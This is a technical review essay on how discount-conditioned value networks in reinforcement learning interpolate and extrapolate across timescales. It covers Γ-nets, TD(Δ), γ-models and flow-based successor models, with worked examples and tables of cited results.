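While tuning their networks, Sherstan and colleagues found that the configuration with the lowest squared error was sometimes useless because it gave the same output in every state, roughly the average of the true values.

Suppose two states have true values of 7 and 9. A network that outputs 8 for both has a mean squared error of 1. Another network outputs 8.5 and 10.5. It gets the difference between the states right but is 1.5 too high in both, so its mean squared error is 2.25. Ranking by squared error would put the constant network first. In general, a network that always outputs the average true value has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the true values across states. It therefore ranks above a network whose estimates follow the true values whenever that variance is smaller than the other network's mean squared error.

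To exclude such networks, they also computed the correlation, across the evaluation states, between each network's outputs and the averages from the 1,000 episodes. They compared squared errors only for configurations with a positive correlation. This is a lenient filter, since a correlation of 0.1 would pass. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the values are accurate, because doubling every output would make them badly wrong without changing the correlation. Squared error detects errors of that kind, while correlation detects outputs that don't track how the value changes from state to state.

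The correlations in the thesis's plots for the five games range from roughly 0.3 to 1, depending on the game, timescale and variant, so even networks that passed the filter often tracked the true values only loosely.

Errors in the estimates may have causes other than conditioning on the discount. In a separate experiment in Sherstan's thesis, a network with a fixed discount of 0.9 predicted the discounted future brightness of each pixel in a 3D video game. Its predictions followed the true signal closely for some pixels but stayed constant for others.

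In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a related collapse in the discount itself. Their agent learned a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state, which multiplied the next state's value in the training target. The value network didn't receive the discount as an input. When they trained the discount to reduce the squared temporal-difference error on a simulated navigation task, it became almost identical across states, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. A version that measured the error on held-out data also collapsed, to an average of 0.9, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments they reported. A lower discount makes the target depend less on later value estimates, so lowering it can reduce the error without learning anything about the future. Training the discount against returns over several steps avoided the collapse and raised the standard deviation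 to 0.022.

A Γ-net can't use that shortcut, because the experimenter chooses the discounts. But it can still output the average value at each discount regardless of the state. Its values would then rise plausibly with γ, but a timing readout would give the same arrival time whether the reward was two steps away or eighty.

### Later experiments mostly measured performance

Most other experiments with a discount as an input measured task performance, which is weaker evidence about the accuracy of value estimates because an agent with poor estimates can still choose good actions if it ranks them correctly.

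In the best-known result of this kind, which predates Γ-nets, Xu and colleagues removed the discount input from both the policy and value networks of an agent that adjusted its own discount as it learned. Its median score on 57 Atari games fell from 267.9% of the human level to 183%, below the 211.9% of an agent with a fixed discount. The input clearly helped the agent, but the scores don't measure how accurate its value estimates were at any discount.

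In the thesis, Sherstan attached a Γ-net to a standard Atari agent as an auxiliary task, so its predictions served only to improve the features it shared with the agent. The agent scored higher on all five games tested. Its score rose from about 1,000 to 1,710 on Space Invaders and from 115 to 124 on Breakout, a small gain given that scores varied by nearly 30 points between runs. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the Γ-net's values, and the higher scores don't establish it, because inaccurate predictions might also have improved the features.

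In *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022) gave the discount as an input to a network that traded cryptocurrencies and stocks. They compared training on randomly drawn discounts with training on a fixed one. Performance on the training data was lower with random discounts, but they saw no significant difference on the evaluation data. They describe this as "partial evidence" that the network generalises across discounts and call for more extensive tests. They measured rewards, profits and risk-adjusted returns, but didn't compare the network's values with true values at any discount.

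The simulated-car test by Naderian and colleagues has the same limitation.

### No experiment left out a band of discounts

None of these experiments excluded a range of discounts from training and then measured the network's accuracy there. The Γ-net studies come closest because they measured accuracy at many timescales. But their training draws covered the whole range from τ = 1 to τ = 100, which included every test timescale. Some test timescales, such as τ = 1.5, may never have been drawn exactly, but the draws in γ would have included many timescales very close to 1.5. The errors therefore show how well one network can fit many timescales at once, not how accurate it is in a range left out of training.

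A conditioned network should stay fairly accurate across a narrow gap in its training timescales, because the true value can't change by more than the largest expected reward for each unit of τ, and it usually changes much less. If training left out the timescales between 40 and 60 steps, the corridor's true value would be 4.58 at one edge of the gap and 6.15 at the other. A straight line between them gives 5.37 at τ = 50, close to the true value of 5.45. A network whose output ran nearly straight across the gap would do about as well. This result is derived, not measured, and it assumes that the network is accurate at both edges and that its output stays nearly straight between them.

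Testing that assumption on Centipede would take little new work. The experimenter would train two Γ-nets for the same number of updates, one on the full range and one without the timescales between 40 and 60, and compare their errors at τ = 50. The episodes played from the 269 saved states could supply the true values, since their rewards can be discounted at any γ. A much larger error in the second network would be due to the gap, while similar errors would be the first direct evidence that a discount-conditioned network can interpolate across discounts missing from its training.

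## What happens beyond the longest trained horizon?

Above the longest trained timescale, a network has trained timescales on only one side, rather than on both sides as in a gap inside the trained range. Its output there can be wrong for three separate reasons. First, the values it has learned may contain almost no information about distant rewards. Second, training never corrected its output at the longer timescale. Third, past the last trained discount, its output follows whatever curve the architecture and the form of the timescale input produce.

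No one appears to have published a measurement of a discount-conditioned network's accuracy at horizons longer than those it was trained on. The evidence consists of derivations and of experiments with other kinds of input.

### Distant rewards barely affect short-horizon values

In a longer corridor, a single reward of 1 at delay 300 adds 0.9^300, or about 2×10^-14, to the value of the starting tile when γ = 0.9. Neural networks usually store numbers to about seven significant digits, so adding this amount to a value near 1 wouldn't change the stored number.

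| Delay of a reward of 1 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 2×10^-14 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2×10^-46 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

If training stops at γ = 0.9, the trained values at the starting tile are practically the same whether or not the reward exists. At γ = 0.999, the correct value is 0.74 if the reward exists and 0 if it doesn't. A better architecture can't recover this difference from the trained values.

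Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Suppose two processes differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the training window, and a learner sees n samples with random noise of standard deviation σ. No test on those samples can guarantee picking the right process with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the corridor, suppose other rewards add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each return sampled from the starting tile. At γ = 0.9, even with a billion returns, the probability of being right would exceed 1/2 by only about 10⁻¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, where ε is 0.049, about 4,500 returns give a 95% chance of being right.

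The reward is still in the raw data. A robot that walks 300 steps collects it, and tiles close to it have high values even at γ = 0.9. Discounting makes the reward negligible only in the values of distant tiles. The same walks could therefore train a network at γ = 0.999, and it may also be possible to build a long prediction from shorter ones.

Extrapolating to a longer horizon also magnifies errors, because distant rewards contribute little to the value at the trained discount. For a reward at delay 300, going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 multiplies the value by about 15, so an error of 0.01 would become 0.15 even if the delay were known exactly. At delay 1,000 the factor is about 8,500.

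### Nothing corrects the output at an untrained discount

Suppose that training covers discounts up to 0.99 and that the network's values at those discounts are exact. At γ = 0.999, the Bellman equation requires each tile's value to be 0.999 times the next tile's value until the robot reaches the reward, but the network was never trained to meet this requirement.

Suppose the network extrapolates each tile's value linearly in τ beyond γ = 0.99. The tile at delay 0 has a value of 1 at every discount, so its extrapolation is flat and correct. For the tile one step earlier, the extrapolated value at τ = 1,000 (γ = 0.999) is 1.08, but the Bellman target is 0.999. Training at that discount would produce a temporal-difference error of −0.08 and lower the estimate, and similar corrections would spread back along the corridor. Training that stops at γ = 0.99 never makes these corrections, so the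 estimate stays at 1.08.

At the starting tile, 300 steps from the reward, the estimate is 1.39 and the true value is 0.74. The temporal-difference error there is only 0.008, and it would push the estimate up, because the next tile's estimate is also too high. The starting tile's estimate would become correct only once corrections had spread back from the tiles nearer the reward.

Training could include γ = 0.999, but Sherstan and colleagues note that long-timescale predictions can be hard to learn because the returns vary more. Any limit the experimenter sets would also leave longer timescales untrained.

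### How the curve continues

At γ = 0.99 the starting tile has a value of 0.049, and the slope of its value with respect to γ is 300 × 0.99^299, or 14.9. Raising γ by 0.009 along a straight line gives 0.049 + 14.9 × 0.009 = 0.18, a quarter of the true value. The same change raises τ by 900. The slope with respect to τ is 14.9/100², or 0.00149, so a straight line in τ gives 1.39, which is more than the whole reward. The two estimates differ this much even though both lines match the true curve's value and slope at the edge of the trained range.

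The same calculation gives the following estimates for other rewards at γ = 0.999. The last column extrapolates log V linearly in log γ.

| Reward | True value | Straight in γ | Straight in τ | Straight in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at delay 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 0.99 |
| 1 at delay 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.69 | 0.90 |
| 1 at delay 300 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| 1 at delay 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
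| 1 at every step | 1,000 | 190 | 1,000 | 245 |

The best way to extrapolate depends on the task. For steady reward, the value equals τ, so the line in τ is exact and the line in γ underestimates it by a factor of five. For a single reward, the log line is exact and the line in τ can greatly overestimate the value. If no reward is negative, the line in γ and the log line never overestimate, because the true curve is convex in both forms. The line in τ can err in either direction.

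The log column overstates how accurate the estimates would be in practice, because it assumes exact trained values. For the reward at delay 1,000, the value at γ = 0.99 is only 0.00004. If the network's output there is too high by 0.001 and its slope in γ is still correct, the log estimate at γ = 0.999 drops from 0.37 to 0.0015. Even the correct form of continuation is unreliable when the reward contributes less to the trained value than the network's error.

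These errors also affect estimates of when a reward will arrive. For the reward at delay 300, applying the two-discount formula at γ = 0.99 and 0.999 gives an estimated delay of 145 steps with the line in γ and 369 with the line in τ.

Extrapolation also depends on how the output is scaled. With loss scaling, a Γ-net's raw output is (1−γ)V. If that output continues as a straight line a + bγ, dividing by 1−γ gives (a + b)τ − b, which is linear in τ. A scaled network that extrapolates linearly in γ therefore gives 1.39 for the reward at delay 300, the same as an unscaled network that extrapolates linearly in τ. A scaled network that extrapolates linearly in τ gives 9.45. For steady reward, the raw output is 1 at every discount, so both scaled versions give the correct 1,000.

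Γ-nets receive both γ and τ/100 as inputs, which makes their extrapolation ambiguous. Each input determines the other, so the training inputs all lie on a single curve. The data therefore fix the combined slope at the longest trained horizon but not how much of it comes from each input. This split strongly affects predictions at longer horizons, because going from τ = 100 to τ = 1,000 raises the γ input by 0.009 and the τ/100 input by 9. Two networks with identical values and slopes at γ = 0.99 could output 1.39 and 9.45 at γ = 0.999.

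### What trained networks do outside their data

These calculations assume that a network's outputs continue in a straight line beyond the training range, and there is good evidence that many networks do this. ReLUs are common network units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on several functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation. The paper also proves that the outputs of very wide two-layer ReLU networks, under idealised training, approach straight lines along any such direction.

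The networks did well on linear functions and poorly on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for linear functions, the proof that they extrapolate correctly requires training data in every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always negative or one input never changed. A timescale is never negative, so a network that receives it as γ or τ/100 doesn't meet the proof's condition, even when reward is steady and the target is exactly linear in τ.

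None of these experiments raised a single conditioning number while holding most of the input fixed, as a query at a longer timescale does. Some of the result still applies, because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually become linear as the τ input grows. The γ input can't grow far enough for this to matter, since every timescale above 100 steps lies between 0.99 and 1. If an unscaled network's output is linear over that range, its estimate for a steady reward of 1 can't exceed 200 at any timescale.

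Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range closely. Outside it, the ReLU network continued along its final slope. The network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, grew roughly linearly on both sides and gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

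Rocha and colleagues also distinguish between whether an architecture can represent the target function and whether the training data is enough to identify it among the other functions the architecture can represent. Success requires both. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it trains on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven. Similarly, a value network that can represent the effect of distant rewards won't learn it from data that doesn't reflect those rewards.

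Networks that take images or text as input often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with progressively less familiar inputs, such as rotated digits and photographs with added noise. The outputs drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the fixed bias terms. There were exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

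For a value network trained with squared error, that constant would be roughly the average training target. A network that output this constant would give the same value at γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999, so a timing readout from those two discounts would be 0 steps. This result would be just as wrong as a value of 9.45 for a reward of 1, though it would look less alarming.

Rocha and colleagues explain the two patterns by differences in architecture. They expect errors to grow in networks with few inputs, an unbounded numerical output and no normalisation layers, and predictions to drift towards a constant where the output is bounded, layers are normalised or the input has many dimensions. A Γ-net for Atari has features of both groups. It has an unbounded output and plain ReLU layers, but it also has 514 inputs, of which only the two timescale inputs leave their trained range. Growth seems more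 likely with a τ input, because raising τ/100 from 1 to 10 should strengthen the internal signals, whereas Kang and colleagues saw drift when the signals weakened. This is a guess based on the mechanism, and neither group tested a conditioning input of this kind.

Experiments with other functions directly support the effect of the encoding. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on sin(x) over one full period and tested them on the next. With x as the input, the average error on the new period was 156% of the function's average size. With sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, it was 0.3%, though both networks had fitted the training period equally well. The second encoding works because it maps the new period onto values the network has already seen, which neither γ nor τ does for longer timescales.

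A suitable encoding didn't always let a network extrapolate. In another test, the target was x², the training data ran from 1 to 2 with added noise, and the test range was 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line. On the transformed data, ordinary linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network had an error of 83.3%. The log column in the discount table describes a straight-line fit, so a network trained on log values may not match it.

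### Goals and tasks as inputs

Value networks that take a goal or a task description as input offer closer comparisons. Schaul and colleagues, whose maze agent reached goals in an untrained room, also compressed the table of values for all states and goals. The resulting policies became optimal at a fairly low level of detail, while the values kept getting more accurate as detail was added, so an agent can act well even when its values are still imprecise.

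Extrapolation needs almost no extra work for one kind of task input, the weights that describe how much each feature of the future matters. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) estimate the discounted totals of several such features, such as the number of objects of each type that an agent will pick up. The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of these totals. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the weights, so doubling a weight doubles that feature's contribution, however far the new weight is from those used in training. Value isn't linear in the discount γ, so there is no equivalent shortcut for extrapolating to new discounts.

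The agent still has to find a good policy for the new task. Borsa and colleagues' bound on lost performance includes a term proportional to the gap between the new task and the nearest task the agent can draw on, so the guarantee weakens as that gap grows. The corresponding bound for discounts, the earlier one based on the change in τ, is too loose to help. Between γ = 0.99 and 0.999, it allows a change of 900, while the value of the reward at delay 300 changes by 0.69.

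*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) measured value errors as well as behaviour on a grid of 3 by 4 squares, where each move succeeds with some probability and carries a small penalty. All the networks received a description of the task's rewards, and all except USFA also received a description of the movement probabilities. The experiment tested each network on 620 combinations of success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.95 and step rewards from −0.20 to −0.01.

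| Network | Training settings | Average value error | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Two probabilities, two step rewards | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA | Same as the full method | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reward-only version | Probability always 0.8 | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Probability-only version | Step reward always −0.1 | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The last two rows are the closest existing parallel to testing at an untrained discount, although the discount itself stayed the same throughout. Each version had trained at a single setting of one input, and its value errors rose sharply as the tests moved away from that setting. The full method had trained at both ends of the probability range, so its tests within that range measured interpolation, and its errors stayed much lower.

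The table also shows that good actions don't guarantee accurate value estimates. The probability-only version had the second-best policy but the worst value error.

### Why reaching distant goals isn't enough

The most encouraging results on long horizons come from agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then reach distant ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study when this works in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their main tool is a quasimetric, a measure of distance that may differ between A to B and B to A but obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C is never longer than going via B. Some network architectures guarantee this inequality even before training.

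Some agents always take the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance to the goal. If such an agent's distances form a quasimetric, aiming for the goal can lead to the same action as aiming for a waypoint on the shortest route. If the agent acts optimally for all goals within some distance, it will also act optimally for goals twice as far away, since it can treat the halfway point as its goal. The same argument then extends to four times the distance, eight times, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove this for environments without randomness and extend the result to random ones. The proof requires the agent to succeed on short journeys everywhere, so the route to a distant goal is a new combination of familiar places.

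In practice, success rates fall each time the distance doubles. On a simple navigation task, a method with a quasimetric architecture kept about 80% of its success rate with each doubling, while one that used straight-line distance between learned representations kept about 50%. At those rates, the methods would keep about 51% and 13% of their original success rates at eight times the distance. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on journeys of up to 10 metres and tested it on longer ones. Both the architecture and the learning algorithm affected how much of the success rate remained, and no method kept all of it.

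Structure built into the network helped these agents go beyond their training. But the discount stayed fixed in this work, and longer horizons meant goals that were farther away. The triangle inequality relates distances between different places at the same discount, so it doesn't constrain how the value of one place changes with γ.

Success at reaching goals is also weak evidence that the values are the right size. Doubling every distance would leave every action unchanged and preserve the triangle inequality. But using the doubled distances as delays to predict values at γ = 0.999 would treat a reward of 1 at delay 300 as if it were at delay 600, giving a value of 0.55 instead of 0.74.

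If a journey always takes the same number of steps, an accurate distance is enough to calculate the value of a single reward at any discount. The distance that Myers and colleagues use then equals the number of steps times log(1/γ), so dividing by log(1/γ) recovers the number of steps. This conversion fails when journey times are random. Suppose an agent reaches a goal worth 1 after either 100 or 500 steps, with equal probability. At γ = 0.99 the value is 0.186, the same as for a certain arrival at step 167. Using that 167-step delay at γ = 0.999 gives 0.85, but the true value is 0.76.

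One of their measurements concerns the values more directly. They compared the Bellman errors of two architectures while training both with a different objective. The architecture that generalised better to distant goals had lower errors throughout, so the architecture can make a network's values more consistent across states. The comparison didn't involve queries at a new discount.

### A direct test would need little new data

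The Centipede episodes could test timescales beyond the trained range as well as a gap within it. Sherstan and colleagues measured accuracy only up to τ = 100, but the episodes ran until the game ended. If the reward sequences were kept, discounting them at γ = 0.995 (τ = 200) or γ = 0.999 (τ = 1,000) would give reference values to compare with the trained networks' outputs.

A large error at τ = 1,000 could just mean that long-horizon values are hard to learn in that game. Training another Γ-net on timescales up to 1,000 would test this. If it were accurate at τ = 1,000 and the original weren't, the missing training would be responsible. Splitting the saved states by when their rewards arrive would then help explain the error. If most of the reward comes within 100 steps, the values at trained timescales clearly reflect it, so a large error would suggest that the network extrapolates poorly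 from them. Those values may reflect the reward too weakly for any extrapolation to work if most of it comes much later.

Repeating the test once with γ alone as the input and once with τ alone would measure the effect of the encoding. For a game with steady scoring and a network without loss scaling, the derivation implies that estimates with γ as the input should level off at about twice the value at τ = 100. The true values at τ = 1,000 could be up to ten times the value at τ = 100.

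## Can long horizons be built from shorter ones instead?

If a network has trained only up to γ = 0.99, its shorter-horizon predictions can still be used to estimate a value at γ = 0.999 without querying the network there. Some methods calculate the long-horizon value from these predictions, and others use them as training targets. The result then depends on how accurate the shorter-horizon predictions are and how their errors add up, rather than on how the architecture extrapolates beyond its training data.

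### Learning the difference between two horizons

By the identity linking two discounts, the difference between a state's values at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 is itself a value, with the reward replaced by 0.009 times the next state's value at γ = 0.99. A network can therefore learn this difference by bootstrapping.

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, turned this into a method called TD(Δ). It uses a list of increasing discounts with a separate head for each. The first head learns the ordinary value at the smallest discount. Each later head learns only what its own discount γ adds to the previous one on the list, β:

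W(s) = V(s, γ) − V(s, β)

After a transition from s to s′, the target for this head is

(γ − β)·V(s′, β) + γ·W(s′)

and the sum of all the heads up to γ is the value at γ.

In the long corridor with a single reward of 1 at delay 300, raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 gives an imaginary reward of only 0.0004 at the starting tile, but 0.009 next to the real reward. The last 100 tiles contribute nearly two thirds of the 0.69 gap between the starting tile's values at the two discounts. Bootstrapping therefore brings in information about the reward from tiles close to it.

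This also limits how much errors can grow. If the values at γ = 0.99 are wrong by at most e in every state, and the new head learns its target perfectly, the values at γ = 0.999 are wrong by at most 10e, where 10 is the ratio of the two timescales. Extrapolating from the starting tile alone multiplied an error by 15 for this reward, and by 8,500 for a reward at delay 1,000.

Splitting the value does not help by itself, however. When every head uses a one-step target, these targets add up to r + γV(s′), the ordinary target at the largest discount. Romoff and colleagues prove that a linear learner learns the same values throughout training with or without the split if the heads share a learning rate and have matching settings.

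Any benefit comes from treating the heads differently. Summing more observed rewards before using a value estimate makes a learner less dependent on the estimate but adds random variation to its targets. TD(Δ) can sum rewards over a few steps for short horizons and over many steps for long ones. The paper's error bound has one term for the resulting reduction in variance and another for the added bias, which arises because errors in the short-horizon heads pass into the longer ones.

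A ring of five states allowed a direct test of accuracy because its true values are easy to calculate. The timescales doubled from 1 step up to a maximum that ranged from 4 to 250 steps across experiments, and each head looked ahead a number of steps equal to its timescale. TD(Δ)'s average error was either about the same as a single estimator's or significantly lower, and its advantage tended to grow with the horizon.

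TD(Δ) gave mixed results on Atari. Romoff and colleagues added it to a standard agent, PPO, and chose nine hard games with frequent rewards. One version scored significantly higher than the baselines on five games (by at least one of two statistical tests), about the same on two and lower on two. It scored 13,428 on Qbert, against 11,735 for PPO, but 396 on Zaxxon, against 7,366 for PPO. The two games with lower scores had the rarest rewards of the nine, about one per 100 steps. Raising the shortest timescale brought the scores on both games back to the baseline's level, which is consistent with short-horizon errors having slowed learning.

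TD(Δ) still has no output for a discount that isn't on its list. Romoff and colleagues suggest adding a head for a longer horizon later and starting it at zero, but they didn't test this. Until the new head has trained, the estimate at the longer horizon is the same as the estimate at the previous longest one. In the corridor, the estimate at γ = 0.999 would be 0.05 instead of 0.74.

### Jumping ahead with a model of future states

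A value combines where the agent goes with what it earns there. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced γ-models, which predict only where the agent goes. Suppose again that the agent stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The successor measure, scaled to sum to 1, is the distribution of the state in which it stops. A γ-model is a generative network that samples from this distribution, so each sample jumps ahead τ steps on average.

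The model learns by bootstrapping. After a transition from s to s′, its training sample is s′ itself with probability 1−γ, and otherwise a state that the model generates from s′. After training, the value of a state is τ times the average reward at the states the model samples from it.

This average can be noisy when rewards are rare. In the first corridor, with its prize of 10 at delay 50, only 0.6% of the jumps at γ = 0.99 end on the prize. About six of every 1,000 samples would do so, so an estimate from 1,000 samples of the prize's contribution, whose true value is 6.05, would typically be off by about 2.5 even if the model were perfect.

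To reach a larger discount γ′, Janner and colleagues chain the jumps. The first sample becomes the starting state for a second jump, the second for a third, and so on. The average reward at the nth sample then gets the weight

(1−γ′)(γ′−γ)^(n−1) / (1−γ)^n

and multiplying the weighted sum by 1/(1−γ′) gives the value at γ′.

Extending a model from γ = 0.95 to γ′ = 0.99 takes weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, each 0.8 times the one before. This is because an agent at γ = 0.95 stops with probability 0.05 at each step. If each stop is final with probability 0.2, and the agent otherwise carries on, the chance of a final stop at any step is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which corresponds to γ′ = 0.99. The average number of links equals the ratio of the two timescales, which here is 1/0.2 = 5. Only the weights depend on γ′, so one set of chained samples can supply values at every discount above the model's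 own.

| Discount of the model | Average jump (steps) | Average links to reach γ′ = 0.99 | Links that cover 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.95 and γ′ = 0.99, the first 14 links cover 95% of the weight but can capture less than 95% of the value. For the reward at delay 300, they give a value of 0.033, while the true value is 0.049. The later links have little weight, but they contribute a larger share of the value when the reward is more distant.

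An alternative is to stop after a few links and use a value network for the rest. After H links the remaining weight is ((γ′−γ)/(1−γ))^H, and it goes to the network's value at γ′ in the last sampled state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) gives a simple form of the resulting training target for a single link. With x as a state sampled from s′, it is

r + γ′·[τ·r(x) + ((γ′−γ)/(1−γ))·V(x, γ′)]

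When the discount goes from 0.95 to 0.99, the network's own estimate has a weight of 0.79 in this target, compared with 0.99 in ordinary bootstrapping. With a perfect model, each full round of updates would therefore shrink an error in the long-horizon values by at least 21%, while ordinary bootstrapping guarantees only 1%.

The experiments by Janner and colleagues provide little evidence about chaining, because neither measured the accuracy of a value built from several links. In the first, they compared samples from single jumps with simulated trajectories by eye. In the second, on control, they used one link to combine a model at γ = 0.8 with a value network at γ′ = 0.99, so 95% of the weight fell on the value network. The agent learned about twice as fast as SAC, a standard method.

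### How errors add up along a chain

Each link starts from the state where the previous one ended, so a misplaced sample affects every link after it. Suppose that, from any state, the model puts at most 2% of its samples in the wrong place. After n links, at most 2n% are wrong. The weights for going from 0.95 to 0.99 give an average of five links, so at most 10% of samples are wrong overall. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value at γ′ = 0.99 could then be off by as much as 10, out of a possible 100.

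Training directly at γ′ = 0.99 avoids the chain, but bootstrapping compounds errors during training in much the same way as chaining does. Let η be the largest share of samples by which the model differs from its own training target in any state. At the end of training, its samples can differ from the true distribution by up to τ·η. Chaining multiplies this bound by τ′/τ, so the worst case is τ′·η whatever the model's own discount. At γ′ = 0.99, the bound is 100η for a one-step model chained 100 times on average, a model at 0.95 chained five times, and a model trained directly at 0.99.

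The best discount for the model therefore depends on how η changes with γ. One-step prediction is ordinary supervised learning, so its η may be small. At long horizons the training targets come mostly from the model itself, and η may be larger. Janner and colleagues describe the same trade-off between training-time and test-time errors and conclude that no choice of γ removes both.

These calculations assume that the model is equally accurate wherever a link begins. This assumption can fail badly if a sample lands in an impossible state, such as the inside of a wall. The next link then starts from a state that never occurred in training, so its prediction depends on how the network extrapolates across states, even though chaining avoids extrapolation to new discounts.

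### Longer links

The generative models available in 2020 were hard to train at long horizons. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. The paper's method instead uses flow matching, in which a network turns random noise into a sample by moving it gradually along a learned velocity field.

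The simplest way to bootstrap such a network is to generate a finished sample from s′, draw fresh noise and train the network at s to move from that noise to the sample. The 2025 method instead moves noise only partway towards a sample from s′, then trains the network at s to match the velocity that an older copy of the network gives at that point. This part of the loss has weight γ. The other part, with weight 1−γ, trains the network to move noise towards the observed next state.

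Farebrother and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, matching velocities removes a source of variance from the training gradients. The amount removed includes a factor of γ², so they expected the largest benefit at long horizons. On a maze task, they trained a separate model for each of five timescales from 5 to 100 steps. At 100 steps, the squared error in the values was nearly four orders of magnitude lower than with the simplest version. The benefit grew far more across these timescales than γ² alone can explain, since γ² rises only from 0.64 at γ = 0.8 (5 steps) to 0.98 at γ = 0.99 (100 steps). Errors compounding through the bootstrapped targets are a likely cause of the rest.

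The benefit was smaller on other tasks. For a simulated walker at γ = 0.99, the mean squared value error fell from 225 to 28. A generative adversarial network similar to one Janner and colleagues used had an error of 3,691.

Every model in these comparisons was trained at the discount used to test it, so the results aren't evidence about untrained horizons. They do make chaining more practical. Reaching τ = 1,000 takes 50 links on average with a model accurate to 20 steps, but 10 with one accurate to 100.

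### Training many horizons to agree

In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) gave a single flow model both the policy and the discount as inputs. The discount enters through a learned embedding, together with the three numbers γ, 1−γ and −log(1−γ). The last is the logarithm of the timescale τ, so it rises by 0.69 whenever τ doubles. The researchers found that the three extra inputs made the model more sensitive to the discount, but they gave no figures for the effect.

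They also added a horizon-consistency loss, which builds chaining into training. It pairs a discount γ with a smaller one, β. After a transition to s′, the target distribution for γ works as follows:

1. With probability 1−γ, take s′.
2. Otherwise, jump from s′ to a state x using the model at β. With probability (1−γ)/(1−β), take x.
3. Otherwise, take a sample from the model at γ, starting from x.

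With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the three outcomes have probabilities of 1%, 19.8% and 79.2%. In ordinary bootstrapping, 99% of the target comes from the model's prediction at the same discount, one step ahead. With this target, about a fifth comes from the prediction at the shorter horizon, and the prediction at γ starts 21 steps ahead on average. If β equals γ, the third outcome has zero probability and the target is the ordinary one.

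This loss covered only 25% of each training batch in the maze tasks and 12.5% in the cube tasks (the paper's list of settings has 15% for the cubes). Its targets depend on states that the model generates, so errors in those states can bias the longer predictions. The rest of the batch used ordinary bootstrapping.

Farebrother and colleagues trained models with and without the consistency loss, keeping everything else the same. In some tasks a four-legged robot, the "ant", had to cross a maze, and in others a robot arm had to move one to four cubes. For each of five types of policy, the researchers compared samples from the model at γ = 0.995 with states from real runs. They measured the difference by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of samples into the other. The table shows how much the consistency loss reduced this distance.

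| Task | Four non-hierarchical policy types | Hierarchical policy |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 4–5% | 5% |
| Large maze | 8–11% | 9% |
| Giant maze | 15–28% | 21% |
| One to four cubes | 2–8% | 21–33% |

The largest reduction in a maze was 28%, from 7.29 to 5.25, for one policy type in the giant maze. Reductions in the cube tasks were much smaller, except with the hierarchical policy, which picks a subgoal and then actions to reach it. The measure concerns the positions of states, not rewards, so a 28% reduction doesn't necessarily mean a 28% smaller error in values.

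### Was γ = 0.995 an untrained horizon?

The appendix gives the largest training discount as 0.996, a timescale of 250 steps, so γ = 0.995, at 200 steps, is within the trained range. The measured gains therefore show that the consistency loss improves accuracy near the long end of that range. They don't show that a model can be accurate beyond it.

Training rarely sampled long horizons, though. The algorithm draws γ uniformly between 0 and 0.996, so only 0.6% of draws have a timescale above 100 steps and 0.1% have one above 200. With batches of 256 transitions, a discount above 0.995 appears about once every four updates. That is still about 770,000 draws over 3 million updates, but shorter horizons received far more. The consistency loss may help partly because it transfers what the model learned at shorter horizons to longer ones. An experiment that drew timescales evenly on a logarithmic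 scale could test this explanation.

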